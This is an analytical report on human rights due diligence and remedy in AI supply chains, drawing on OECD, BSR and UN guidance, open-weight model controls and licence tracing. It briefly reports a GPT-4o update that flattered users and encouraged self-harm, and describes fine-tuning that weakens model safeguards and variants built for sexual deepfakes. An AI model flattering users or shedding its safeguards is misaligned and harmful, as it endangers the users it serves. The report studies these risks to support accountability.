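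The OECD and BSR appear to disagree about how much risk a company may accept. The OECD advises companies to set "risk-tolerance thresholds". BSR says risk tolerance should not apply to human rights, because a company must address every potential impact and cannot offset harm to some people with benefits to others. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the OECD uses its thresholds to sort risks and trigger closer checks, which BSR could accept. But the OECD also suggests weighing a safeguard against the benefits of using the system, which is much closer to offsetting.

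Suppose the clinic's system prevents twenty dosing errors a month and introduces one. On BSR's view, the clinic still has to work on the one error, even though the system prevents more errors than it causes. It does not necessarily have to withdraw the system, because that would bring back the other twenty, and BSR accepts trade-offs when rights conflict. This seems the better reading of the Principles, because a good average result is a reason to keep the system running while the clinic fixes it but does not help the patient who gets the wrong dose.

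### Leverage over other companies

When a harm comes from another party's conduct, a company should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change that conduct. If it has too little, it should try to get more.

A developer usually has the most leverage before it grants access. It can ask customers who they are and what they plan to do, refuse those who pose a serious risk of misuse, or withhold particular features. OECD guidance treats contracts as the next opportunity to use leverage. A developer can write its expectations into them, require resellers to do the same, and make long-term deals depend on good conduct.

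Documentation has less force than a contract, but it reaches people who never signed one. Developers can publish a model's limits and unsuitable uses. BSR suggests that data suppliers similarly list "no go's" for each dataset. Documentation also affects who should have known about a risk. If the original developer warned in its notes that fine-tuning can make the model less cautious, the start-up can hardly say it had no reason to check.

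Once customers have access, a developer can monitor for misuse and ask them to correct it. BSR points out that this monitoring conflicts to some degree with privacy, because a company cannot detect abuse without some view of what users are doing. If a customer does not cooperate, the OECD suggests restricting services that the product needs to run, such as updates, technical support or servers. This gives the developer strong leverage over customers whose products depend on its API, but little over those running their own copy of the model.

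When severe harm is happening or imminent, a company should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. The OECD wants a "high bar" before a model that has demonstrably caused harm goes back into service. The company should test the repair extensively, ideally with outsiders involved, and retire the model if no repair is good enough.

Buyers also have leverage, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) describes purchasing as a key chance to deal with risks from the design stage. A buyer can ask for a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components, or for documents that help explain its outputs. Where the risk to human rights is high, the Working Group would put transparency ahead of trade secrets. The OECD protects suppliers more, saying that transparency need not extend to proprietary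 code or datasets unless the law requires it. This difference matters less to the clinic than it might seem, because the clinic most needs error rates from the start-up.

A small customer that asks a developer for its AI system's error rates may get no reply. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights therefore recommends that businesses act together, since many buy from the same few developers. It cites the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 members share tools and guidelines on AI ethics.

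Investors have also pressed technology companies on human rights through the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, the subject of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). From 2022 they approached 44 companies, focusing on those without public AI principles. The OECD credits this with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, which brought the total to 47 of the 150 in the Alliance's benchmark. Publishing principles is a modest demand, and meeting it does not show that a company's products became safer.

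Competitors who cooperate on safety have to respect competition law. The OECD thinks credible initiatives will typically be lawful, and advises companies to be open about them and to consult the competition authority if in doubt.

### Control points and ending a relationship

No clinic can investigate every company behind its software. The OECD suggests focusing on "control points", the few companies in a chain that deal with many others and that already face regulation and audits, or soon will. Its examples for AI are chip manufacturers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and very large online platforms. A company that checks whether a control point does its own due diligence gains some assurance without examining every other company in detail.

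Checks at a control point work best for risks that arise there or earlier. For example, a check on a model developer might reveal that it trained on stolen medical records, and one good check could serve thousands of buyers.

It works much less well for the dosing case. The clinic could examine the original developer, find excellent tests and still learn nothing about the danger, because the start-up introduced it afterwards. The app provider in the image case would find a respectable developer whose licence bans sexual images. Where third parties alter a model, buyers need to check the last company that changed it as well as the one that first trained it. Large hosts might also serve as control points for altered models, since many modifiers distribute their files through them, although the OECD does not name hosts as control points.

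Ending a relationship is the last resort. The OECD accepts it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. If there is a realistic prospect of improvement, the OECD often prefers that the company stay and keep pressing for change. A company that leaves should consider who its departure will hurt. If the developer cut off the start-up's access overnight, the clinic's staff could lose a system they rely on while patients are still in treatment.

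The OECD concedes that only a handful of companies supply general-purpose models and advanced chips, and that their customers may have no alternative. A buyer that cannot switch should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the buyer may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying. A large developer can drop a small customer without much trouble, but the customer may have to rebuild its product to leave the developer, which is one more reason for a buyer to settle the terms before it becomes dependent.

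### Companies that buy AI without developing it

Most businesses that use AI did not build it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights studied these businesses using more than 75 written submissions, expert interviews and consultations. It found that many had adopted AI quickly, without adequate ways to identify and prevent harm, and were only beginning to work out how the systems they bought might affect human rights.

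One reason is that the necessary knowledge is spread across teams. In the clinic, the purchasing office knows what the contract says, the IT staff know how the software connects to patient records, and the doctors know which errors would be dangerous. Nobody knows all of this unless the clinic makes these people talk to one another. The Working Group regards cooperation between departments as good practice in general.

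Responsibility for the harm is also often unclear. The Working Group gives the example of Spain's national football league, which was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection impact assessment before biometric identification systems were introduced in stadiums. The league contested the fine, claiming it was not responsible for processing the biometric data.

Whether the league was right about data protection law depends on that law's definitions. Its argument would help it little under the Guiding Principles, because a company can be involved in a harm even if someone else operates the system. A league that helped bring biometric checks to its stadiums should have asked how they would affect supporters' privacy.

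According to the Working Group, small companies often deploy AI to save money and lack the staff to understand how it works or to put safeguards around it. Their size does not excuse them, but the OECD encourages them to share costs through industry schemes and asks larger companies to prioritize helping their smaller partners. It does not say what a small company should do if no scheme exists and its larger partner won't help. For a small clinic, the sensible minimum is probably to refuse any medical product whose supplier can't produce test results, and to keep a qualified person between the product and the patient.

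The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights collected examples of better practice. H&M Group reviews all its AI projects against a checklist and reviews each product again after launch. In 2021 Just Eat, the food delivery company, signed a collective agreement in Spain that gave workers the right to information about algorithms and created a commission to supervise changes to them. The Working Group does not report what these arrangements achieved, such as how many projects H&M rejected or changed because of its checklist. It insists that a company cannot outsource its responsibility, even to AI tools that screen suppliers for human rights problems.

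### The position of users

Because the Guiding Principles give individuals no duties, BSR leaves individual users out of its recommendations for each role, although it adds that they should avoid deliberate misuse.

Business users are in a different position because the Principles apply to them as companies. When a nurse at the clinic types in a question, the clinic is responsible for training the nurse and checking the answer. Freelancers who sell AI-generated work are arguably businesses too, since the corporate responsibility applies to businesses of any size. The hobbyist in the image case might become a business by charging for altered models.

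Companies can influence private users mainly through usage policies, the rules people accept when they open an account. A provider can enforce these policies by blocking requests, limiting how often someone uses the system or closing the account. They work only if the provider runs the system and wants to enforce them. In the image case, the app's provider earns money from a model altered to make sexual images, so it has little incentive to ban customers for making them.

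That leaves criminal and civil law. Where making or sharing a sexual image of a real person without consent is an offence, the police can pursue the user, and the classmate may be able to sue. Both require identifying who made the image. The app's provider probably has its customers' payment details, so the user may be much easier to identify than the anonymous hobbyist.

Companies can still be responsible when a user is at fault. In 2023, the OECD revised its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, the general standard behind its AI guidance. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the revised text makes clear that a company can contribute to harm done by individual users or consumers. It also extends due diligence to foreseeable misuse and calls for action before and at the point of sale. The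 app's provider therefore cannot respond to the classmate simply by blaming its customer.

The 2023 text is also relevant to free downloads, because it counts entities that "receive, license, buy or use" a company's products among its business relationships. On that wording, the start-up has a business relationship with the original developer because it received the model under a licence, even though it paid nothing and never made contact. The hobbyist fits less easily, as a private person rather than an entity in a supply chain. But the hobbyist is still an individual user of the model, so the developer may have contributed to the harm if its own conduct made the misuse substantially easier.

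### Criticism of the OECD guidance

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, spent two years pressing for stronger text. It credits the OECD with covering steps that many parallel laws and standards miss, and with stressing the involvement of affected people throughout. It mainly objects that the OECD neither lists the wide range of harms from AI nor works through examples. Petterson reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar objection and wanted concrete recommendations on labour rights and recognition of the role of collective bargaining.

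The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this will keep the guidance from becoming outdated. That is a fair point about a technology that changes every few months, but sexual images, biased hiring and covert monitoring of workers were well-known harms by 2026. A small company without a human rights specialist would get more help from a worked example of each than from advice to consult other frameworks. The OECD plans to publish online models for particular risks and types of company, which may provide some of this help.

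OECD Watch also criticises the OECD for failing to address governments, especially repressive ones, as users of AI. This matters to developers because a government can be the customer with the most power to do harm and the one over which a seller has the least leverage. The omission is only partial, because the OECD does tell companies to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. OECD Watch's remaining complaint is that the OECD only hints at how weak other AI standards are on remedy and on consulting affected people.

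### What companies publish about their due diligence

Companies have published little evidence of human rights due diligence on AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies, assessed 200 of the most influential digital technology companies for its 2026 benchmark. None provided evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering the AI they develop, buy or deploy. More companies publish AI principles. According to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 38% of major technology companies have done so, compared with 31% in the 2023 benchmark, which covered fewer companies.

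A score of zero out of 200 partly reflects a demanding test. According to WikiRate, a site that publishes the data, a company had to disclose the scope of its assessments, the people affected and the risks found, and show that it consulted stakeholders and monitored impacts throughout the life of the system. A company that did this work well but did not publish it would fail. But under Principle 21, companies should communicate how they address their impacts, so failing to disclose is itself a shortcoming, and it leaves a buyer such as the clinic with little information.

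The largest platforms do somewhat better on older subjects, such as governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) grades 14 companies and 43 of their services on what they disclose about these subjects. Microsoft came first with 50%, followed by Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%, while Amazon and the Russian company VK came last with 27%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. Most scores had improved since 2022, but X, formerly Twitter, had the largest fall in the index's history after it eliminated its human rights team.

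Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent conducted regular assessments of how government rules affect expression and privacy. Only Alphabet disclosed any assessment of the human rights impacts of targeted advertising, and Ranking Digital Rights could not tell whether that assessment was part of a systematic process. Its index did not rank OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, does assess the leading AI laboratories in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The previous edition, from winter 2025, found that none of eight leading companies had a credible plan to prevent catastrophe, according to Euronews (2025). Safety in this sense overlaps with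 human rights, but a laboratory could test thoroughly whether its models help people make biological weapons and still do nothing for the classmate.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. Developers can permit a harmful use as well as forbid it, and the people affected usually have no say in either decision. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 to ask about the human rights risks of military use. OpenAI replied a week later, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the exchange.

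## How remedy works

Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy, or work with others to provide one, through a legitimate process. This applies even if the company was careful and did not foresee the harm or could not prevent it.

A company that is only linked to the harm need not provide remedy, but the OECD expects it to use its leverage to get the responsible company to take part. If the original developer in the dosing case were only linked to the injury, it would not owe the patient remedy, but it should still press the start-up to answer the complaint.

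Two verbs in Principle 22 are open to interpretation. One is "identify", since the principle applies where companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to a harm. Read narrowly, that covers only harms the company has itself identified, as the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer notes in *Part 16* (2025), a chapter of a draft commentary on the Principles. A company that never looked would then owe no remedy. Backer adds that other principles expect companies to avoid harm and to have systems for finding it, which may widen the duty. The wider reading fits the rest of the Principles better, since what a company should have known counts against it elsewhere.

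The other verb is "cooperate". Backer thinks it may mean only working with others to make some outcome possible, or sharing their aim. The start-up would cooperate in the first sense if it forwarded the patient's letters to the clinic, and in the second if it opened its test records and helped to work out what went wrong.

### Courts, public bodies and company channels

Under Principle 25, states must take appropriate steps to ensure that victims of business abuse within their territory or jurisdiction can get an effective remedy. Principles 26 to 30 describe three routes: courts, public bodies outside the courts, and complaint channels run by companies or industry groups. A 2017 United Nations report noted that the Principles contain criteria for the last two routes but do not explain what counts as an effective remedy.

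Courts are the core of the remedy system. *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (2016), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out what a private claim needs to succeed. The law must cover the abuse and make clear which kinds of corporate involvement create liability. The claimant must be able to pay for the case and, if it crosses a border, get swift help from authorities abroad. The court must be able to order a suitable remedy and enforce it. If any of these conditions is missing, the claimant may get nothing, and OHCHR found that private claims often fail to reach judgment.

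Company law can also be an obstacle. A parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary just because it owns the shares, even when the subsidiary is insolvent and only the parent has money. If the start-up in the dosing case were a small subsidiary, the patient might win against a company that could not pay. What a court may award also depends on local law, which differs between the EU and the United States.

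Under Principle 27, states should provide public bodies such as ombudsmen, national human rights institutions and government complaints offices as well as courts. Courts cannot handle every case, even when they have enough money. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found in 2025 that existing mechanisms often lack resources and enforcement powers. A few states have begun to set up digital rights units with the technical expertise to handle complaints about AI.

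Under Principle 29, companies should also run their own complaint channels, or join shared ones, for anyone they may affect, including people who are not customers. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse, and the company must not use its channel to keep people out of court. According to the Working Group, the consulting firm Accenture has a procedure through which staff and others can raise concerns about its AI. Principle 30 extends the expectation to industry initiatives, so an alliance of AI companies that adopted a human rights code should give outsiders a way to complain about breaches.

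Principle 31 contains eight criteria for judging a complaint channel outside the courts. The last applies only to channels that companies help to run.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it could mean for an AI complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | The team that launched the product does not decide complaints about it |
| Accessible | Affected people know about it and get help to use it | The classmate can complain without opening an account with the app |
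| Predictable | A clear procedure with a rough time for each stage | The app provider publishes a deadline for dealing with sexual images, ideally in hours |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to information and expertise | The patient receives the relevant records and an explanation of them from someone independent |
| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can judge performance | The company reports whether it has traced the output, and publishes totals of complaints and outcomes |
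| Rights-compatible | Outcomes agree with international human rights | The clinic does not treat a refund as enough for an injury |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Reports reach the people who can change the filters or retrain the model |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults likely users on the design and seeks agreed solutions | Patients help to design the clinic's process, and an outsider decides cases that the parties cannot settle |

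A "report this answer" button may work well for an app's users, but it fails the accessibility test for the classmate, who has never opened the app.

### Following a complaint about a wrong dose

If the patient in the dosing case recovers and wants to know what happened, they first have to learn that an AI system was involved. If the clinic never mentioned the software, the patient will probably blame the doctor, and the start-up may never hear of the injury. The UN Working Group calls the lack of transparency about AI a key obstacle to remedy. It wants people to be notified before a system goes into use and again when the system affects their rights. It also recommends public registration of AI systems that businesses and public bodies deploy.

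Notice is of limited use if no one has to act on it. New York City requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audit results, but the law does not require them to act on the findings, as Xiao, Zou and colleagues point out in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025).

Next, someone has to trace the dose to a specific model and version. That takes a record of the question, the answer, the version in use that day and any change the staff made. Nobody can reliably recreate the answer later, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and the start-up may have updated its product since. If neither company kept a log, the dose can't be traced to the model.

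Tracing the output also does not fully explain the fault. AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help other industries isolate and correct failures easily, according to Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025). A car maker can trace a bad brake to a batch and replace it, but the start-up's model has no separate part that contains the dosing error, which may come from the original training, the fine-tuning or both.

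The UN Working Group recommends shifting the burden of proof for AI harms from individuals to businesses and public authorities. This would give the clinic a strong reason to keep logs, because a missing record would hurt the clinic's case instead of the patient's. But a rule that puts the burden on "businesses" does not settle which of three businesses bears it, and each could try to meet it by blaming the other two.

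Even if the logs survive and show that the start-up's model recommended the dose, some company still has to admit its part. The clinic may answer that it relied on a medical product, the start-up that a pharmacist should have checked the dose, and the original developer that it had never heard of the clinic or the start-up. All three answers could be true, but none is a complete defence, because several companies can contribute to the same harm. Each company's lawyers will also worry that an admission to the patient will later be used as evidence in court.

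According to the commentary to Principle 31, a company cannot legitimately both be the subject of a complaint and decide its outcome alone. The commentary recommends that the parties try to reach agreement through dialogue, and that an independent third party decide if they cannot. Without that third party, the patient's complaint depends on a company being willing to rule against itself.

Once a company accepts its part, the OECD wants the remedy to put the person, where possible, in the position they would have been in without the harm. It lists five options, which can be combined:

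- *Restitution* restores what the person lost. For the classmate, the nearest thing is deleting every copy of the image that anyone can find.
- *Compensation* is money for harm that can be given a price, such as the patient's medical bills and lost earnings.
- *Rehabilitation* covers medical and psychological care as well as legal and social services.
- *Satisfaction* includes an acknowledgement of the facts, an apology, and fines or prison sentences for those responsible.
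- *Guarantees of non-repetition* are steps to prevent another case, including shutting the system down.

Money may matter most to a patient who has missed months of work, while the classmate may care more about getting the image removed and preventing another. A company that chooses a remedy without asking them could easily provide the wrong one.

BSR's *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025), a set of training slides, gives examples of remedy. Some would help the victim directly, such as free healthcare for harm to health. Others mainly improve the product, such as fine-tuning the model again or publishing a blog post that admits the error. Those are reasonable additions to direct help, but alone they would not treat a patient's injury or cover the medical bills.

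The last step is to check that the fix worked and to look for other people affected by the same problem. The start-up should warn every clinic that uses the product, and the clinics should search their records for patients who received similar advice. BSR wants deployers to report problems to the application builder regularly, without being asked. If the clinic instead paid the patient to keep quiet, the patient would be compensated, but the start-up might go on selling the same model.

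### What happened after 1,060 AI incidents

Pi and Proctor (2025) argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that AI regulation concentrates on prevention and also needs ways to remedy the harm that still occurs. Xiao and colleagues measured how often harm is remedied by taking 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-maintained public collection of AI controversies, and recording what companies, regulators and others did afterwards.

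The organisation responsible at least communicated about the harm in 51% of the incidents, but some form of remedy followed in only 15%. There was compensation in 6%, and the organisation discontinued the product or feature in 4%. Reform, such as a change of law or company policy, was more common, at 28%.

These figures are rough. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to classify most of the incidents, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so the true figure for compensation could be well above or below 6%. The collection also relies on news reports, so it misses private settlements and many harms that journalists never hear about. Counting the settlements would raise the share of harms with a remedy, but counting the unreported harms would probably lower it, because a company under no public pressure has less reason to pay. Still, companies in these cases were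 far more likely to talk about a harm than to pay for it, and it would take a very large error to close the gap between 51% and 6%.

### A single point of contact

The patient's complaint is hard to resolve partly because it involves three companies. BSR proposes that when remedy needs several companies in the chain, one of them should have the duty to coordinate it. That company would be the victim's single point of contact, organising each company's part and telling the victim what each is doing, which would prevent "finger-pointing". BSR expects this would usually be the company that deals directly with the affected person.

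In the dosing case that is the clinic, which knows the patient and has the medical records. But a small clinic may not be able to get a large developer to answer its emails. The start-up might do better, since it has a contract with the clinic and knows what it changed in the model.

BSR's rule of thumb gives no clear answer in the image case, because the classmate never dealt with any of the companies. The app provider is best placed to respond, because it can identify the user's account and block further images, but it also has the most to lose from a full investigation. The host can remove the altered model but probably knows nothing about the picture. Police or social services would also have to take part. Someone outside the chain, such as a victim support organisation, may be a better coordinator than any of the companies.

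A company that volunteers to coordinate takes on burdens that the others avoid. It has to pay staff to deal with the complaint, and its name will be the one that journalists and the victim's lawyer know. It also collects evidence about its own part in the harm, while the other companies can wait to see what it finds. Coordinating may even look like an admission of responsibility, although a company can help without owing a remedy.

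Companies could reduce this disincentive by agreeing on responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The contract between the clinic and the start-up could name the contact, split the costs and require both to keep logs and answer questions within a set number of days. It could also state that coordinating is not an admission of fault. Contracts work less well further up the chain, where the original developer may have given its model away to people it has never met. A law that named a default contact would reach more companies and remove the disadvantage of volunteering.

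### National Contact Points

A person who cannot resolve a complaint with the companies can take it to a National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Every government that follows the Guidelines must have one. According to Accountability Console, a website about complaint procedures, the Guidelines cover human rights, consumer interests, and science and technology, among other subjects. A complaint about an AI product therefore falls within their scope.

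OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and complaints* describes a complaint process with five stages. If the complaint involves several contact points, they first coordinate. The contact point in charge then makes an initial assessment. If it accepts the complaint, it offers to help the parties reach an agreement, usually through mediation. At the end, it publishes a statement, and it may later check what the company did.

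According to the UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025) of a trade union complaint about a bank, the office decides at this stage of a complaint only whether the issues merit further examination, not whether the company followed the Guidelines. The contact point of the country where the issues arose normally handles the case, which helps a patient complaining about a start-up based abroad.

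Contact points must handle complaints, but companies take part voluntarily (OECD Watch, 2024). A contact point cannot force the start-up into mediation, order it to pay the patient or take its product off the market. OECD Watch advises complainants to make the complaint part of a broader strategy. The Guidelines are addressed to multinational enterprises, so a complaint would suit a large model developer better than a single local clinic.

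One person can still file a complaint against several companies. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (June 2026) dealt with an individual's complaint about multinationals in health, retail and administrative services. An organisation can also file for someone else, which might spare the classmate from confronting the companies in person.

That happened in a complaint about a digital service in Colombia, which the OECD's *An NGO, on behalf of an individual & a company* records. In June 2021 an NGO complained on behalf of one person that a foreign information services company had broken at least six requirements of Colombia's data protection law. The NGO relied on the Guidelines' chapter on consumer interests. The Colombian contact point published its final statement in February 2022. Someone whose data a chatbot had leaked could make much the same complaint.

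### Harms with no single victim

All these routes work best for people who can identify what happened to them. BSR expects many harms from generative AI, such as disinformation and job losses, to be cumulative or to affect society as a whole. It thinks companies cannot remedy these harms alone and will need to work with courts, governments and nonprofits.

Sometimes an AI system harms people who cannot tell that they were harmed. Suppose a hiring tool marks down ten thousand applicants by a few points each. Perhaps two hundred lose an interview as a result, but no applicant knows whether they are among them. According to the commentary to Principle 26, a lack of class actions or similar procedures can keep people like these from getting an effective remedy. Because the employer has the applications, it could provide much of the remedy without a court by correcting the tool, scoring everyone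 again and offering interviews to those who should have had one.

Disinformation is harder to remedy, because the loss may fall on an electorate more than on any particular voter. Suppose a chatbot gives ten thousand people the wrong polling date. Before election day, the company could use its logs to send each of them a correction, which would come close to restitution. After election day, nobody can restore the votes they lost. For this kind of harm, a remedy that takes eight months would mostly document what went wrong, though the company could still acknowledge the error and make sure it does not happen again.

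The test for contribution also fits these harms badly. If a hundred AI tools each help spread a false story about an election, every company can call its own share trivial, and none of them owes anything even though the total effect is large. It would be fairer to measure how much harm each product did across everyone it reached. By that measure, a tool that generated a million false posts made a substantial contribution, even if ninety-nine others did the same.

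Someone also has to make the complaint. The UN Working Group wants civil society and academia to help affected people seek remedies and challenge harmful uses of AI. If no affected person comes forward, an election watchdog that noticed the wrong polling date would be a sensible complainant. A company could let the watchdog use its ordinary complaint channel, since under Principle 29 people can raise a concern before anyone's rights have been harmed.

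## What developers can control after releasing model weights

The OECD's list of remedies includes shutting down the harmful system. A developer can do that while its model runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, nothing it does to its own copy affects the working copies other people have.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

The comparison below draws mainly on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the safety measures that still work once weights are public.

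| Control | Model served from the developer's computers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening customers | The developer can check who is applying and refuse an account | The developer can ask people to accept conditions before downloading, but they can pass copies to others who never saw them |
| Logging | The developer can record requests and answers and look for misuse | The developer sees nothing of what people do with their copies |
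| Cutting off a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close, and a downloaded copy keeps working |
| Correcting a fault | The developer updates the model for its customers | The developer can publish a corrected version, but each holder has to choose to install it |
| Recalling the model | The developer stops serving it | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies stay in use |

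In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version because it ran the model on its own servers. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight language model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Withdrawing an open-weight model late is still better than not withdrawing it, because withdrawal can make the model much harder to get.

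The controls over a hosted model have limits too. A customer can lie about its plans, and logs reveal misuse only if somebody examines them. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report on a 2024 workshop held by GitHub and the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang accept that people can misuse hosted models but think the developer's direct control allows a quicker response.

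When a developer publishes weights, most of these controls pass to whoever runs a copy. That is the app's provider in the image case, and either the start-up or the clinic in the dosing case, depending on whose computers the product uses. If the classmate's picture had come from a model on the user's own laptop, no company would have had any of these controls.

### Decisions before release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, intentionally or accidentally. A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before it publishes the weights.

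A developer can start with the training data. A model that never learned something dangerous is harder to adapt for dangerous use than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. According to Casper and colleagues, leaving out material on a whole field of science seems to give lasting protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Results also vary with the details, and one attempt at filtering had no effect when applied to gpt-oss. Another project's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. Much of this evidence concerns scientific knowledge in language models, so it is of little help in judging whether an image developer could prevent the hobbyist's variant by leaving out sexual pictures.

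Before releasing a model's weights, developers need to test how it could behave after other people modify it, as well as how it behaves unmodified. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing, including tests of deliberately altered copies. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available, and released it. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this sensible but object that OpenAI set its own standard and judged itself against it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

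The original developer in the dosing case could run a more modest test. It could fine-tune its own model on ordinary medical material, check whether the fine-tuned model is less cautious about doses, and publish the findings so that the start-up knows what to look for.

A developer that releases a model in stages can still change its mind before it publishes the weights. It might first offer the model through an API and watch for unexpected uses, then share the weights with selected researchers, and finally publish them. Every stage except the last is reversible, so the developer has to decide beforehand what evidence would stop it from continuing.

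Developers can publish filters for others to install, as Meta does with Llama Guard, though anyone running the model can leave them out. They can also document a model's purpose, performance and limits, usually in a model card, but these cards get shorter as others adapt the model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a variant made from it. About 30% of the variants' cards contained a phrase showing that software had written at least part of them. A warning about doses in the original card may well be missing from the page that the start-up's customers read.

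After release, the developer can publish new warnings and corrected versions. It can also rely on its licence and ask hosts to remove variants that break it. Relying on the licence and requesting removal both require the developer to know that a variant exists and which model it came from.

### Millions of models with patchy records

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 2.9 million of them in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European watchdog group. Many are variants of other models. Laufer and colleagues collected descriptions of 1.86 million models on the site and drew family trees from the labels that link variants to their parents. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many of them contributed by outside developers. The researchers could trace licences across 320,065 steps from a parent to a variant.

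Those are only the recorded steps. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models, 96% of which had at least one important field missing or wrong in their descriptions. The faulty field may not be the model's origin, but such descriptions are a poor basis for tracing a harmful answer back through several companies.

Few people try to trace models very far. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the programmers looked further back than a model's immediate parent. Respondents also encountered undocumented base models. The true shares may be lower, because only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited programmers took part, and people willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about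 documentation probably care about it more than most.

In the dosing case, the start-up may have left no public record, because a company that sells a medical product has little reason to upload its fine-tuned model to a public site. The original developer could search every model's family tree on Hugging Face without learning that the start-up exists.

### Variants made to imitate real people

The image case is fairly close to common practice. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the variants of image models that people had made to depict identifiable individuals. They first collected every model on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total.

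The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models by hand, using names and descriptions from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those people were women. Fewer than 200 of these variants were on Hugging Face.

"Celebrity" was a loose label. One of the women had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, which makes her more like the classmate than a film star. The tagged models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts uploaded only one each, so banning the busiest uploaders would help but would leave many others.

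The study's count could overstate or understate how many variants people used for sexual images. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not establish how many of the variants were used this way. Only 14.5% of the tagged models carried the tag "sexy", although Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason not to advertise that purpose. The count also leaves out everything that people shared privately.

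### Licences that restrict use

A licence is the permission that a rights holder gives others to copy, change and share a work. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use as long as people keep the licence text and the credits. Use-restricting licences also list forbidden uses and typically require anyone who shares the model to pass on the terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires people who share Gemma, or a variant of it, to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

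Such licences have become more common. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face used OpenRAIL, an early licence of this type, in September 2022. By April 2025, about 7% had a licence written specifically for AI models, based on counts in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). Part of the rise is due to the second figure covering a wider group of licences.

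Licence terms are often lost before a model reaches a finished product. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of the steps from parent model to variant, mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. When Gemma's licence changed, it was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts sexual content. Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models from Hugging Face into some 136,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the project's looser licence dropped restrictions that came with the model. Only 0.4% of the projects built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

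The 0.4% figure overstates the problem. A new label does not prove a breach, because these licences generally let an application's own code carry different terms if the developer includes the model's licence alongside it. But there is reason to doubt that many developers include it. A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 95.8% of models labelled with simple, permissive terms lacked the full licence text. People who do not attach a one-page licence are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

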